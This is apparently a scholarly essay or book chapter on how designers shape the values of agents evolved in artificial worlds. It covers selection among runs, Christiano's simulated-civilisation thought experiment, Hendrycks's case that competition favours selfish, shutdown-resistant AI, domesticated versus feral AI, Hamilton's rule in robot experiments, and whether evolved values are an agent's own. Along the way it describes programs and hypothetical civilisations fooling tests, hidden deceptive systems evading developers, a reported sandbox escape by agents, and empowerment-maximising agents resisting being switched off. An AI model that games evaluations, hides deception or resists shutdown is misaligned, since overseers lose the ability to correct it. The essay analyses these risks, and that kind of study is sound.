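Experimenters can even largely erase the fitness differences that chance has produced between populations by changing their environment. After 2,000 generations on glucose, the 12 populations differed widely in how well they grew on maltose, a sugar they hadn't been living on. Researchers founded three new populations from each and grew them on maltose for 1,000 generations, after which their fitness was much more similar. Blount and colleagues add that such convergence becomes less likely the longer populations have been apart.

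The argument from chance therefore shows that a design may not determine the outcome of a run, but not that the design has no influence on it. A casino owner can't choose where a roulette ball lands, but can change the odds by changing the wheel. On a wheel with 18 red pockets, 18 black and one green zero, a bet on red loses an average of 1/37 of its stake, or 2.7%. Adding a second zero raises the average loss to 2/38, or 5.3%, so the owner makes nearly twice as much on average, even though each spin is as random as before.

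Designers of artificial worlds are less able than a casino owner to calculate the odds they set. Ecoffet and colleagues warn that the starting conditions of an open-ended search may be so remote from its products that nobody can predict the effects of even a subtle change. They judge that the evidence on Gould's question, whether evolution would repeat itself if replayed, supports no simple conclusion. They also think there may be higher-level regularities that researchers could learn to exploit. Until researchers find such regularities, designers may often change the odds without knowing in which direction.

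### Choosing among runs

A designer who can't control or predict a single run can still do many runs and keep the one with the best result. Suppose agents evolve to share food in 10% of runs, purely by luck. The chance that at least one of n runs produces sharing is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

| Number of runs | Chance that at least one produces sharing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
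| 50 | 99.5% |

If the designer does 50 runs and keeps one where sharing evolved, the surviving agents will almost certainly share. The designer introduces a preference for sharing by choosing which runs to delete, as did the designer who built several worlds and kept the one where sharing evolved.

The same thing happens when a value varies by degrees. If the amount of sharing follows a bell curve across runs, the best of 10 runs will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5.

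This method can't find a value that the design never produces, and it would need almost 700,000 runs for an even chance of finding one that arises once in a million runs. Selecting for one value also doesn't affect unrelated ones. If half of all runs produce agents that are wary of strangers, whether or not they share, then about half of the designers who select for sharing will end up with wary agents. These designers' agents share because the designers preferred it, but chance determines their attitude to strangers, with odds set by the design.

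Researchers select among runs all the time, often without thinking of it as selection. Sims gave each creature time to finish falling before the program measured its speed. Krcah rewrote the score for jumping. In an Avida experiment, Charles Ofria tried to eliminate mutants that reproduced faster than their parents, and needed several attempts because the programs evolved to behave differently when the system tested them. Lehman and colleagues describe people fixing bugs and changing experiments until the unwanted results stop. Many of these repairs only make a simulation's physics more realistic, but a repair made because the agents were selfish would reflect a preference about how agents should behave.

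Publication also filters results. Lehman and colleagues note that papers conventionally report the final successful experiments as if they were the only ones. Suppose 100 laboratories each evolve a population, and 20 of the populations cooperate. If researchers publish 80% of the cooperative results and 20% of the others, readers will see 16 populations of each kind. Half of the published populations cooperate, compared with a fifth of those that evolved, so newcomers who start from published populations choose from a sample that overrepresents cooperation.

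Sheth and colleagues recommend some filtering of this kind for safety, with people deciding which results a system may carry forward. Companies would have a similar effect if they deployed only the agents they like. So even where chance plays a large part in what evolves, people may play a larger part in determining what survives.

### A simulated civilisation on trial

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a thought experiment that takes selection among runs about as far as it can go. People simulate the Earth and keep restarting the simulation until evolution produces intelligent life and a civilisation. When that civilisation is slightly less mature than ours, the people running the simulation show it the real world and hand over control. Christiano called the plan implausible, but used it to ask whether people could ever be right to hand the future to an AI that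 isn't aligned with them.

Christiano uses "aligned" narrowly, for an AI that is trying to do what its operators want. A *good successor* is an AI that we could reasonably give control of the world, whatever it is trying to do. More exactly, Christiano would rather give it control than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. An aligned AI is a good successor because its operators would keep control. The simulated civilisation wouldn't be aligned, since it would have its own aims.

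The argument that a civilisation evolved in a simulation might still be a good successor starts from the golden rule. Suppose many civilisations face the same danger from AI, and each hands its world to a civilisation that evolved in its simulation. They would all in effect swap places, which seems better than each running a 10% risk of extinction. But selfish civilisations would keep their own worlds and also receive the worlds of others.

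Christiano proposes testing the simulated civilisation first. The people running the simulation would hand over control only to a civilisation that would do the same in their position. They could study how its members and institutions make decisions, and give the simulated world a convincing sky and fossil record so that its inhabitants believed they had evolved naturally. If only one civilisation in ten would hand over control, people would need ten attempts on average, so Christiano estimates that the search would cost ten times as much.

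One reader objected that this is alignment under another name. People would hand over the world only because they expected the newcomers to be more or less friendly, so the civilisation would be a good successor exactly when it happened to share the values those people cared about. The objection seems right about influence. The civilisation would be nice by chance rather than by design, but it would be in charge because the people who screened it wanted niceness.

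Christiano's distinction still matters, because the test is narrow. It covers only whether a civilisation would treat others fairly in one kind of situation, and evolution would still shape its art, religion, family life and ambitions. An aligned AI would let people go on thinking about what they want and change their minds. Handing over to a good successor would be permanent, so Christiano strongly prefers an aligned AI and treats the successor as a fallback. When pressed for a number, Christiano guessed that good successors might recover 25% of the value lost by failing to align AI, but thought further reflection could move this to 0% or above 90%.

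The plan also needs a very good test. Suppose one civilisation in ten is nice, and 95% of nice civilisations and 10% of the others pass the test. Out of 1,000 civilisations, 95 nice ones and 90 others would pass, so nearly half of those that passed would not be nice. A second test would help only if it caught civilisations that had fooled the first. Christiano acknowledges that the argument depends on whether a civilisation could look nice and later break the bargain. Ofria's programs evolved to get past a test without understanding its purpose, and a civilisation that suspected it was in a simulation could deliberately fool the test.

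Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes a similarly structured proposal for a more ordinary kind of AI. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* argues for giving most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values shift as they reflect, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. The later changes are the purpose of the plan, so Sheth and colleagues' warning about early checks applies fully. Testing would have to assess how the AIs reason about values, because the values they hold during the test might not last.

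### Would more evolution-like training help?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shares part of the intuition behind Christiano's experiment. He wants a future with strange new minds and expects humanity's descendants to have values that would baffle people today. He also guesses that evolved aliens would tend to do better things with the universe than a misaligned AI would, because their values formed through a process more like our own evolution. Even so, he argues that developers should not make AI by a more evolution-like process.

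Soares argues that human kindness depended on an unusual combination of circumstances. Our ancestors needed allies outside their families. They weren't clever enough to calculate how much each act of kindness would help them reproduce, so they evolved a more general concern for others. They then became powerful quickly, before natural selection had time to narrow that concern again. A developer who put many AIs in a pen and rewarded them for multiplying would probably recreate none of these circumstances. AI systems are built very differently from animals, and the pen would differ from the ancestral environment in ways the developer didn't know were important. Soares expects such an attempt to make almost no progress, and adds that the guess about aliens could easily be wrong too.

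*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a 2024 essay that takes up Christiano's question, suggests that pessimism about unaligned AI often rests on the stereotype of the paperclip maximiser. People tend to assume that without extraordinary efforts an AI will have alien or random preferences. This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats the paperclip maximiser as a forecast, but Soares's argument about the pen depends only on the claim that kindness is sensitive to details that developers don't know how to copy.

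Christiano has a weak intuition to the contrary. He doubts that the moral value of the resulting civilisation would change much if the planets in the simulation were 10% smaller, or if people nudged some of the randomness to make life more likely. The two views are compatible, because Christiano imagines something close to a copy of the Earth and Soares imagines a crude enclosure. Every system that anyone could actually build falls between those extremes, and the disagreement about these systems is over how much the agents' values depend on the design. If Soares is right about them, developers who rely on evolution will greatly affect whether their agents are kind, but will have very little idea how to make them so.

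## Whether evolution reaches the same values whatever the design

Soares thinks kindness depends on details of evolution that developers don't know how to copy. The opposite view is that evolution produces some values from almost any starting point. Eyes evolved separately in many branches of life because seeing is useful to animals with very different bodies and surroundings. If some values are just as widely useful, they should appear in almost any world where agents compete, reproduce and die, whatever else the designer chose.

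Convergence is the strongest argument that evolved values are independent of designers' choices. If the outcome depends partly on chance, designers can still change the odds that a value evolves, but under full convergence those odds would be the same for every design. Designers might know exactly which value would evolve and be unable to prevent it, except by not using evolution at all.

The worlds also have to differ in the design choices that could shape values. An attraction to food may evolve on every map, for instance, but perhaps only because every designer decided that agents could starve. The two most promising candidates for convergence are self-preservation, which tends to bring competition, and cooperation.

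### Selection for selfishness

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will make the most influential AI systems selfish, even if some developers build unselfish ones. AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection because companies build many different ones, copy and modify the successful ones, and drop the rest.

Hendrycks suggests that resistance to shutdown could be a convergent trait, as eyes are in animals. If one AI system is easy to switch off and another is so embedded in a company's daily work that switching it off would be costly, the company is more likely to keep the second. Similarly, a system told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so it will tend to lose business to the other system.

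Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. For example, male lions kill other males' cubs, which lets them have more cubs of their own, but they need not intend that result. The claim is therefore about behaviour, and quite different values could lead agents to behave selfishly.

The simulations described earlier show how different evolved values can be. Any lasting population descends from agents that survived long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation in this thin sense is close to guaranteed. But Kanagawa and Doya's simulated animals evolved to like pitfalls that injured them, and agents in Bejjani and colleagues' grid world became less aggressive when attacks did less damage.

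Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Hendrycks's conditions, but note that dog breeding does too. Breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and this selection has made many breeds meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich therefore think what matters is who controls reproduction. A population is *domesticated* if people decide which members reproduce, and it *goes feral* if it escapes that control. The two philosophers consider current AI systems domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

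Hendrycks expects market competition to weaken this control, as companies hand more decisions to AI and accept looser constraints. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition helped make flying safer, because passengers avoid airlines that crash. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has many more uses and engineers understand it less well. They also warn that a domesticated system can be dangerous. An army could breed AI for attack, as people have bred fighting dogs.

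A small calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose selfish systems spread 10% faster per generation than other systems, but developers detect and withdraw a fraction q of them each time. The selfish systems gain ground only if

1.1 × (1 − q) > 1

which means that developers catch fewer than about 9% of them. If developers catch half, the ratio of selfish systems to others falls by 45% per generation. But if some selfish systems hide well enough that developers catch only 5% of them, the ratio of these hidden systems to unselfish ones grows by 4.5% per generation and doubles in about 16.

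*Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, argues for this second possibility. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes the three authors' main objections to comparing AI with domestic animals. They argue that farmers select for traits such as the taste of milk, which hardly affect their control over a cow, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which could make it harder to control. Imperfect containment could also favour AI that evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

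Boudry answers that decades of selection for skill have not made chess programs harder to control, and that AI companies retrain models that deceive people, so deception lowers a model's fitness. The chess example is weak because a chess program can only play chess. The retraining argument is better, but it holds only while companies can detect most of the deception. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure how far a deployed system has acquired the ability to evolve, because the distinction between breeder and ecosystem is otherwise hard to apply.

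A reader of Boudry's later essay *What Does AI Want?* argued that the line between domesticated and feral AI has already collapsed, because in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a sandbox and hacked the platform Hugging Face. Those agents certainly escaped their operators' control, but to be feral in Boudry and Friederich's sense, they would also have had to reproduce on their own. Selection could act on them only if their copies inherited differences that affected how well they spread.

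The two sides agree about what would happen if a population of AI agents evolved without supervision. Boudry and Friederich expect that agents competing for survival and resources over many generations would come to seek dominance. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) includes a request that any AI model reading it not make itself evolve, partly because evolving replicators become species that compete for resources.

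This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to free an AI's values by removing every score and letting agents reproduce as they can. Boudry and Friederich's reassurance depends on people controlling reproduction, which such a designer gives up. The tendency to selfishness may be fairly general among feral populations, but a designer still decides whether to create one.

### When cooperation can last

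Selection doesn't always favour selfishness. Vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours, and some bacteria kill themselves to supply others with nitrogen. Biologists can work out when such behaviour will last by asking whether a strategy is *evolutionarily stable*, meaning that once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative does better. Write E(X, Y) for the payoff to an agent that plays X against one that plays Y. Strategy S is stable if, for every alternative T, either

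E(S, S) > E(T, S)

or

E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T)

Suppose helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives its partner 3. Two helpers get 2 points each, and two non-helpers get nothing. When a helper meets a non-helper, the helper loses 1 and the non-helper gains 3. A population of helpers is unstable because a lone non-helper gets 3 while everyone else gets 2, but a population of non-helpers is stable because a lone helper loses 1 while the others get 0. If agents meet at random and only once, selection favours not helping in every such world.

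The result can reverse when agents tend to meet their relatives. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that a costly helping behaviour spreads when

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness, roughly how much more likely than average the recipient is to share the helper's genes. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so with the same numbers rb is 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, and helping spreads. Cousins have a relatedness of 1/8, so rb is only 0.375 and it doesn't.

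Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the rule on simulated robots. Groups of eight robots pushed food items to a white wall. Each robot's 33 genes set the connections in its neural network, including those that determined whether it kept the reward for an item or shared it equally among the other seven. The researchers measured altruism as the proportion of items shared. They ran 500 generations, in which a robot's chance of passing on its genes was proportional to its fitness.

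They set relatedness by putting clones in the same group. For example, a group might contain three copies of one robot, three of another and two of a third. Of the 56 ways to pick a robot and then a groupmate, 14 give a pair of clones, so the relatedness is 0.25. They set the cost and benefit by choosing how many fitness points robots got for kept and shared food. They evolved 20 populations for each combination of five levels of relatedness and five ratios of cost to benefit, or 500 populations in all.

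Altruism evolved whenever r was greater than c/b and stayed close to zero when r was smaller. The rule held even though the robots violated several assumptions biologists usually make when deriving it. For instance, many mutations had large effects, and their effects often depended on the robot's other genes.

Where r equalled c/b, sharing made no difference to how well a robot's genes spread, so chance determined how much sharing evolved. Populations shared about half their food on average, as they had at the start, but the amount varied widely from one population to another. A standardised measure of this variation was 0.204, compared with 0.018 where selection favoured sharing and 0.015 where it opposed it.

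The same rule held in all 25 designs, but the robots' behaviour did not converge. They shared nearly everything in some designs and almost nothing in others. Anyone who knew the two numbers the researchers had set could predict which outcome would evolve, except where the numbers balanced. A general law of evolution can therefore make values vary predictably with the design, and a designer who understands the law can use it to choose those values.

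Other robot experiments show the same dependence. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots evolved to help partners that were clones, but when paired with unrelated robots, they helped even less than they would have by accident. The review *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes robots that evolved to push tokens together when every token was too heavy for one robot. When the experimenters added small tokens, unrelated robots pushed those, while related robots cooperated on the heavy tokens.

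In a world without a score, nobody enters r, b or c directly, but the world's rules still determine them. If newborns stay near their parents, neighbours are likely to be relatives. If food comes in pieces too large for one agent to eat, an agent loses little by sharing.

### Cooperation through shared rewards

Softmax wants to cultivate cooperation deliberately. Its mission statement, *Align to flourish*, defines *organic alignment* as what happens when individuals who depend on one another adopt their group's flourishing as a shared goal. Its main example is the body, where liver cells and muscle cells do different work but share an interest in the whole organism. Softmax argues that top-down control fails when the controller is wrong, which becomes more likely as the AI becomes smarter than the controller. It expects organic alignment to improve with intelligence, because smarter agents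 are better at learning their role in a group.

The company uses reinforcement learning to train many agents together in simple game-like worlds. It wants agents to learn to align in small groups first. These groups would then act as larger agents and learn to align with one another, and so on up to a scale at which they could align with people.

One of these worlds, Metta AI, is open source. Its project page describes a grid where agents harvest diamonds, turn them into energy at charging stations, and spend the energy at an altar to earn rewards. Agents can share energy, leave markers for one another, or attack, which freezes the victim and lets the attacker steal its resources. The game can give each pair of agents a kinship score, sampled from a distribution, or divide agents into teams or larger families. The reward sharing is meant to imitate family bonds, so that agents learn to coordinate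 with close kin, negotiate with distant kin and compete with strangers. The project also plans a form of mate selection, in which agents would accept a loss to share future rewards.

Neither document reports experimental results, but a simple version of reward sharing shows what we should expect. Suppose an agent receives its own reward plus a fraction k of its partner's. Helping costs the agent 1 and gives the partner 3, so it changes the agent's total by

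3k − 1

which is positive when k is above 1/3. This is Hamilton's rule with the kinship score in place of relatedness. An agent that learns well will help close kin because the designer has made it profitable.

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, work out such a reward in full. Each agent has a made-up genome, which is just a row of numbers. The similarity h between two agents is the fraction of positions where their numbers match, so [1, 1, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 1, 0] have a similarity of 3/4. Each agent's reward is its own payoff plus h times its partner's. For the helping game above, this changes the payoffs as follows:

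| Agent's choice and partner's choice | Own payoff | Reward when h = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both help | 2 | 3.5 |
| Agent helps, partner doesn't | −1 | 1.25 |
| Agent doesn't help, partner does | 3 | 2.25 |
| Neither helps | 0 | 0 |

Whatever its partner does, an agent does better by not helping under the original payoffs and by helping under the new rewards.

In their first experiment, 64 agents with different genomes all played one another repeatedly. They could recognise each opponent but couldn't see its genome. They learned to cooperate with opponents whose genetic similarity to them exceeded c/b, which matches Hamilton's rule. When the researchers removed the shared part of the reward, every agent defected.

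The match is less surprising than it looks, because the rule follows from the reward formula by the same arithmetic as above. The genomes had an effect only through that formula, and no agent reproduced. The experiment shows that simple learners can learn whom to help to increase their own reward, but it is not evidence that evolution would make them helpful.

In a second experiment, Rosseau and colleagues connected agents mostly to others with the same genome and limited each agent to one strategy for all opponents. Some cooperation appeared even without shared rewards, although less than with them. This result is more interesting for the convergence argument because nobody had written cooperation into those agents' rewards, although the researchers had still decided which agents would meet.

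If agents in Metta learn to cooperate, the best way to test whether they have a lasting preference for it would be to stop sharing rewards, or to introduce strangers with a kinship score of zero, and see whether they keep helping. They might, since Brown and Young found that agents trained on one goal often keep some attraction to it after the goal changes. Even then, the preference would have come from rewards that the designers deliberately shared.

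Extending the approach to people raises a further problem, because people and AI systems lack the close kinship of the cells in an animal's body, nearly all of which descend from one fertilised egg. Hendrycks argues that kin selection would make AI systems favour one another over us, and that they would stop returning favours once people had little left to offer. Softmax's hope therefore depends on people and AI continuing to need each other, or on agents continuing to care after that need has gone.

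### Replaying human evolution

If arbitrary worlds won't reliably produce kindness, a designer could copy the parts of human evolution that did. One proposal, meant as a fallback in case alignment proves intractable, would reproduce only the features of human evolution and culture that matter for values, rather than simulating a whole Earth as Christiano's thought experiment required. These features might include the way genes lay out the brain, the ability to learn what others are thinking by questioning them, and the pair bonds that make romantic love possible. The proposal's author gives it less than a 20% chance of being a good idea.

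Leaving one item off a list of human values, such as the love of novelty, might ruin the future that an AI built from that list. A small change to the evolutionary history that produced those values might do much less damage, because the process could still produce most of them. The author thinks fewer than 100 features may be enough to recover half of what makes human values worth having.

A hundred features would still be hard to get right. If all of them were necessary and designers had an independent 99% chance of reproducing each one, they would succeed about 37% of the time. At 95%, they would succeed about 0.6% of the time. The plan therefore requires a limited kind of convergence, in which most errors do only a little harm.

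Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the origins of human social instincts, expects the plan to be irrelevant in practice because developers who train AI more cheaply would finish first. The author shares this worry, and thinks developers might agree to use three times as much computing power as a rival method but probably not a thousand times as much. Byrnes also thinks the result would succeed only by a very low standard, such as being no worse than a violent-tempered human who grew up on an alien planet. Byrnes argues that anyone who would accept that standard has a good chance of meeting it without evolution.

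Byrnes is also less confident than the author that the evolved creatures would avoid building a dangerous AI of their own. Even if they were kind, competition might favour successors without social instincts, or lead the creatures to remove those instincts from themselves. Byrnes prefers the more direct approach of working out which brain circuits produce human social instincts, and how.

The plan would not free the agents from their designers' preferences even if it worked perfectly. The designers would choose each feature because it seemed likely to produce humanlike values. The author also suggests selectively breeding the last few generations for wide moral concern and a willingness to cooperate with other species.

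### Would agreement be evidence of moral truth?

If agents in very different worlds came to hold the same value, their agreement might seem to support that value, just as agreement among independent laboratories supports a measurement. Some technology leaders go further and regard AI replacing humans as natural or even desirable. Hendrycks objects that many of them confuse evolution with progress.

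*Evolutionary debunking arguments* challenge the idea that evolved agreement points to moral truth. As Dale and Saad (2024) describe it in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, the usual form of these arguments is that natural selection significantly shaped our values but does not track moral truth, so we are not justified in holding them. Dale and Saad illustrate this with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true (one species does grow wild there), but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

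Dale and Saad apply the argument to human values and to the problem of deciding which values an AI should have. It extends easily to evolved agents. If a thousand people had taken the same pill, their agreement about baobabs would be no better evidence than one person's belief. In terms of probability, let T be the claim that a value is correct and A the observation that evolved agents agree on it. Then

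P(T | A) / P(not T | A) = [P(A | T) / P(A | not T)] × [P(T) / P(not T)]

If agents agree on a value because it helps them reproduce, and it would help just as much if it were mistaken, the first ratio on the right is 1 and their agreement doesn't change the odds. This applies to Waibel's robots, whose sharing depended on r and c/b, not on whether sharing is morally right.

Dale and Saad call the status of such arguments "extremely controversial". Many moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, reject these arguments. David Enoch replies that a third factor can connect evolution with moral truth. Selection favours creatures that value survival, because they are more likely to survive. If survival is usually good, selection therefore pushes creatures towards the true belief that it is, even though the belief's truth plays no part in the selection.

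The obvious objection is that this reply assumes a moral claim in order to defend moral claims. Realists answer that we can't show our eyesight is reliable without eventually trusting our senses, yet few people conclude that we know nothing about the world. This defence is reasonable, but the two cases differ. A prey animal that misjudges where a predator is will probably get eaten, while an animal with a false moral belief may do very well. For evolved AI, the reply would also support only the view that survival is good, not the view that an agent's own survival matters more than everyone else's.

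Another realist reply is that people may have discovered moral truths through reason, as they discovered mathematics that no ancestor needed. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution casts doubt on egoism but not on impartial concern for everyone, because we have little reason to expect selection to produce such concern.

On this view, agreement is better evidence when selection can't explain it. Agents that cared only for their kin would be weak evidence, because Hamilton's rule already predicts that. The evidence would be stronger if agents in many different worlds came, through reasoning, to care about unrelated strangers who could neither repay nor punish them. Researchers would first have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as human text in the training data, shared rewards, or an instinct for helping relatives that the agents had come to apply to everyone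 nearby.

Even agreement of this kind might not protect people. Hendrycks points out that an AI that discovered moral truth would be safe only if that truth were good for humans and the AI chose to act on it. For example, a powerful AI that reasoned its way to utilitarianism might decide to replace us with beings that get more pleasure from the same resources.

The philosopher Sharon Street draws a different lesson from debunking. She argues that moral truths depend on the attitudes of those who make moral judgements, so a different course of evolution could have led to different moral truths. If she is right, agents that all evolved the same attitudes would share a morality, but it would not be true independently of them. If their attitudes varied with the design, as the robots' sharing did, a designer could influence both what a population of reasoning agents valued and what was right for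 them.

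## Whether evolved values are the agent's own

If Street is right, a designer might influence both what agents value and what is right for them. The values could still be the agents' own, in the last of the five senses distinguished earlier, just as a child's honesty can be the child's own although the parents taught it. Conversely, a value that depends on no designer's choices might be something an agent merely has, like a reflex. Researchers disagree about what makes a value an agent's own. Some think a goal can belong only to something that has to keep itself alive, while others think it depends on the agent's past or on its present ability to think about what it wants.

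### Having something to lose

Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, take the first view. They draw on enactive cognitive science, which explains minds starting from how living things sustain themselves. A thermostat acts as if it wanted the room to be warm, but the goal belongs to the person who set it. Adding parts doesn't change this. Froese and Ziemke also discuss a robot with two inputs labelled hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but only an observer takes them to mean hunger and thirst.

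The core of their account comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas. A machine still exists when it isn't running, but an organism dies if its metabolism stops for good. Events can therefore be good or bad for the organism itself, whatever anyone else thinks of them.

Froese and Ziemke turn this idea into two requirements. *Constitutive autonomy* means that a system produces and maintains itself as a distinct thing, as a living cell does. This alone gives the system only a crude standard, by which everything short of destruction is equally good. *Adaptivity* means that the system also detects when it is heading towards destruction and acts to avoid it, so some situations are better for it than others.

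A limit that somebody else imposes does not count as the agent's own. Froese and Ziemke give the example of a robot that has to keep moving on a table without falling off. The experimenters could add a rule that it must stay on one side. Crossing the middle would then be a failure only to the experimenters, because it would make no difference to the robot.

Most artificial worlds seem to have the same problem. Kanagawa and Doya's simulated prey die only because the program removes them when their energy falls below zero. They don't build or repair their bodies, and if a programmer deleted the check, they would carry on with negative energy, so their resemblance to starving animals may be fairly superficial. The programs in Tierra are a little more like living things, since they at least construct their own offspring, but each one stays in memory without having to maintain itself until the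 reaper removes it.

Froese and Ziemke don't think ordinary evolutionary methods can solve this. An evolutionary algorithm selects among individuals, so a designer has to specify, at least roughly, what an individual is. To get around this, Froese and Di Paolo (2008) suggest in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?* that experimenters evolve a simulated medium instead of agents, selecting for conditions in which a self-maintaining system might form. The experimenters would then have to check whether each result contained such a system. The model Froese and Di Paolo built to illustrate the idea did not meet all their criteria.

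Even if the method worked, designers could still use it to pursue their own preferences. Froese and Ziemke describe the task as designing an environment that produces an agent with "the desired kind of behavior". They want the designer to have no direct influence on the agent, but a designer who picks an environment to produce a desired behavior has considerable indirect influence. On the enactive view, then, a goal can belong to an agent and still reflect what a designer wanted.

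Froese and Ziemke call their two enactive requirements necessary but not sufficient, and admit that the link between metabolism and having a point of view isn't logically necessary. Enactive researchers also disagree about whether a simulation of a self-maintaining system would itself be self-maintaining. If it wouldn't, then on the enactive view no agent in a simulated world could have goals of its own, however it evolved.

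### A value signal that lost its meaning

Some neuroscientists and roboticists have proposed that an agent needs a built-in value system, a separate part that evaluates how well things are going and guides learning. Rohde and Di Paolo, in *“Value Signals” and Adaptation*, tested whether such a part can hold an agent's values. They evolved simulated two-wheeled robots to approach lights while producing a signal that tracked how close they were. Each robot's two sensors could detect whether a light was in view but not how far away it was.

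In the robot that Rohde and Di Paolo analysed, the signal depended only on which sensors detected the light:

| Sensors that detect the light | Signal |
|---|---|
| Neither, or only the right | About 0 |
| Both | About 0.5 |
| Only the left | About 0.8 |

This way of judging distance worked because of how the robot moved, even though it looks senseless. The robot turned right until its left sensor detected the light, approached with the light mostly in view of both sensors, and then circled the light anticlockwise. By the time only the left sensor detected the light, the robot had usually arrived.

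Rohde and Di Paolo then kept the signal's wiring fixed and let evolution change the three connections between the robot's sensors and its motors. They selected only for a high signal, as a stand-in for learning guided by a value system. The robot soon got worse at finding lights, and after 50 generations it was avoiding them.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a robot spends 20% of its time searching, 40% approaching and 40% circling the light. Its average signal is

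0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.52

A robot that always keeps the light on its left gets an average signal of 0.8, at any distance from the light. Selection for the signal therefore favours keeping the light on the left over reaching it. Rohde and Di Paolo call this *semantic drift*, because the signal stays the same while what it indicates changes. They conclude that a value signal has meaning only as part of the whole agent and its behaviour. Designers could fix the signal's meaning in advance, but then the agent could never acquire new values.

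The experiment was small, and its second stage removed all selection for reaching lights. In Kanagawa and Doya's world, animals that learned harmful behavior from their rewards would have fewer children, so selection would limit this kind of drift. The result is still a reason to be careful about inferring an agent's values from its parts. We call a negative w_pred "fear" because its sensor responds to predators. If the same sensor responded to food, the same number would make the animal avoid eating.

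### Empowerment as a goal of the agent's own

Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, think they have found a value that meets Froese and Ziemke's requirements. *Empowerment* measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it will sense next:

empowerment = the largest possible value of I(next sensor reading; action)

Here I is the number of bits of information that the reading gives about which action the agent took, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions. If every action has a certain outcome, empowerment is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. Suppose an agent can sense its position, and can stay still or move in any of four directions:

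| Situation | Distinct outcomes | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Corridor | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Boxed in | 1 | 0 bits |

An agent that maximises empowerment will move from a corridor to an open floor, even if nobody has given it a task there. It moves because the open floor gives it more options, whether or not it uses them.

Guckelsberger and Salge treat zero empowerment as a kind of death, because an agent without any empowerment can't do anything to save itself. For example, a switched-off robot may have a full battery, but it can't influence what happens to it. They accept that a robot that maintained its empowerment would therefore try to stop people from switching it off.

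But using empowerment is itself a design choice. Guckelsberger and Salge concede that empowerment does not emerge by itself, and that maximising it does not make an agent's existence precarious. They still argue that it is "sufficiently intrinsic" because it refers only to the agent's own sensors and actions, not to an outside task. Yet a designer usually supplies the sensors and actions too. Without a position sensor, the agent in the table would have zero empowerment even on the open floor. If it had a thermometer and a heater, it would have a reason to stay where it could control the temperature.

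A designer who chooses empowerment knowing that it leads agents to resist being switched off has at least accepted that result. This is true even if the designer chose it because it seems neutral, since it leaves open what the agent does with its options.

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton ask in a later paper, *Addressing the "Why?" in Computational Creativity*, when a model of motivation reflects the system's own goals rather than its designer's. They imagine repeatedly asking "why?" of The Painting Fool, a program that paints portraits. It chose a style because a newspaper article had set its simulated mood. It read the article because its programmer told it to, and the programmer did so to make it seem more creative. Guckelsberger and colleagues want an agent for which such questions end in its own need to keep existing.

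An empowerment-driven agent could give that kind of answer only if it would cease to exist without its options. Otherwise, it still wants them because somebody programmed it to. A designer could make the agent's existence precarious, which might make the goal more the agent's own, but that too would be the designer's decision.

### A robot that guards its sleeping owner

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) tells a story that makes it hard to dismiss a purpose just because it came from outside the agent. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. You can't rely on your descendants to look after you, and a fixed capsule couldn't move if somebody decided to build a road through its site. So you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can find energy and move out of danger.

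You will be asleep, so the robot has to make its own plans. Other people may have built robots too, so yours may also have to compete or form alliances with them. It works out secondary goals, some of which lead to projects that last a century. Despite your best efforts, some of these may be bad for you. Another robot might persuade yours to abandon its mission for a different one.

Dennett mainly argues against the belief that human thoughts have meaning in their own right, while an artifact's states get their meaning only from the people who made or use it. On that view, a robot that exists only to protect you never really plans or decides anything. Dennett answers that people are in the same position, because natural selection built our bodies and brains as what the biologist Richard Dawkins called survival machines for genes. Our interests can diverge from those of our genes, and we can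 even learn to ignore reproduction and choose another highest good. But if serving someone else's purpose made all the robot's purposes second-hand, ours would be second-hand too.

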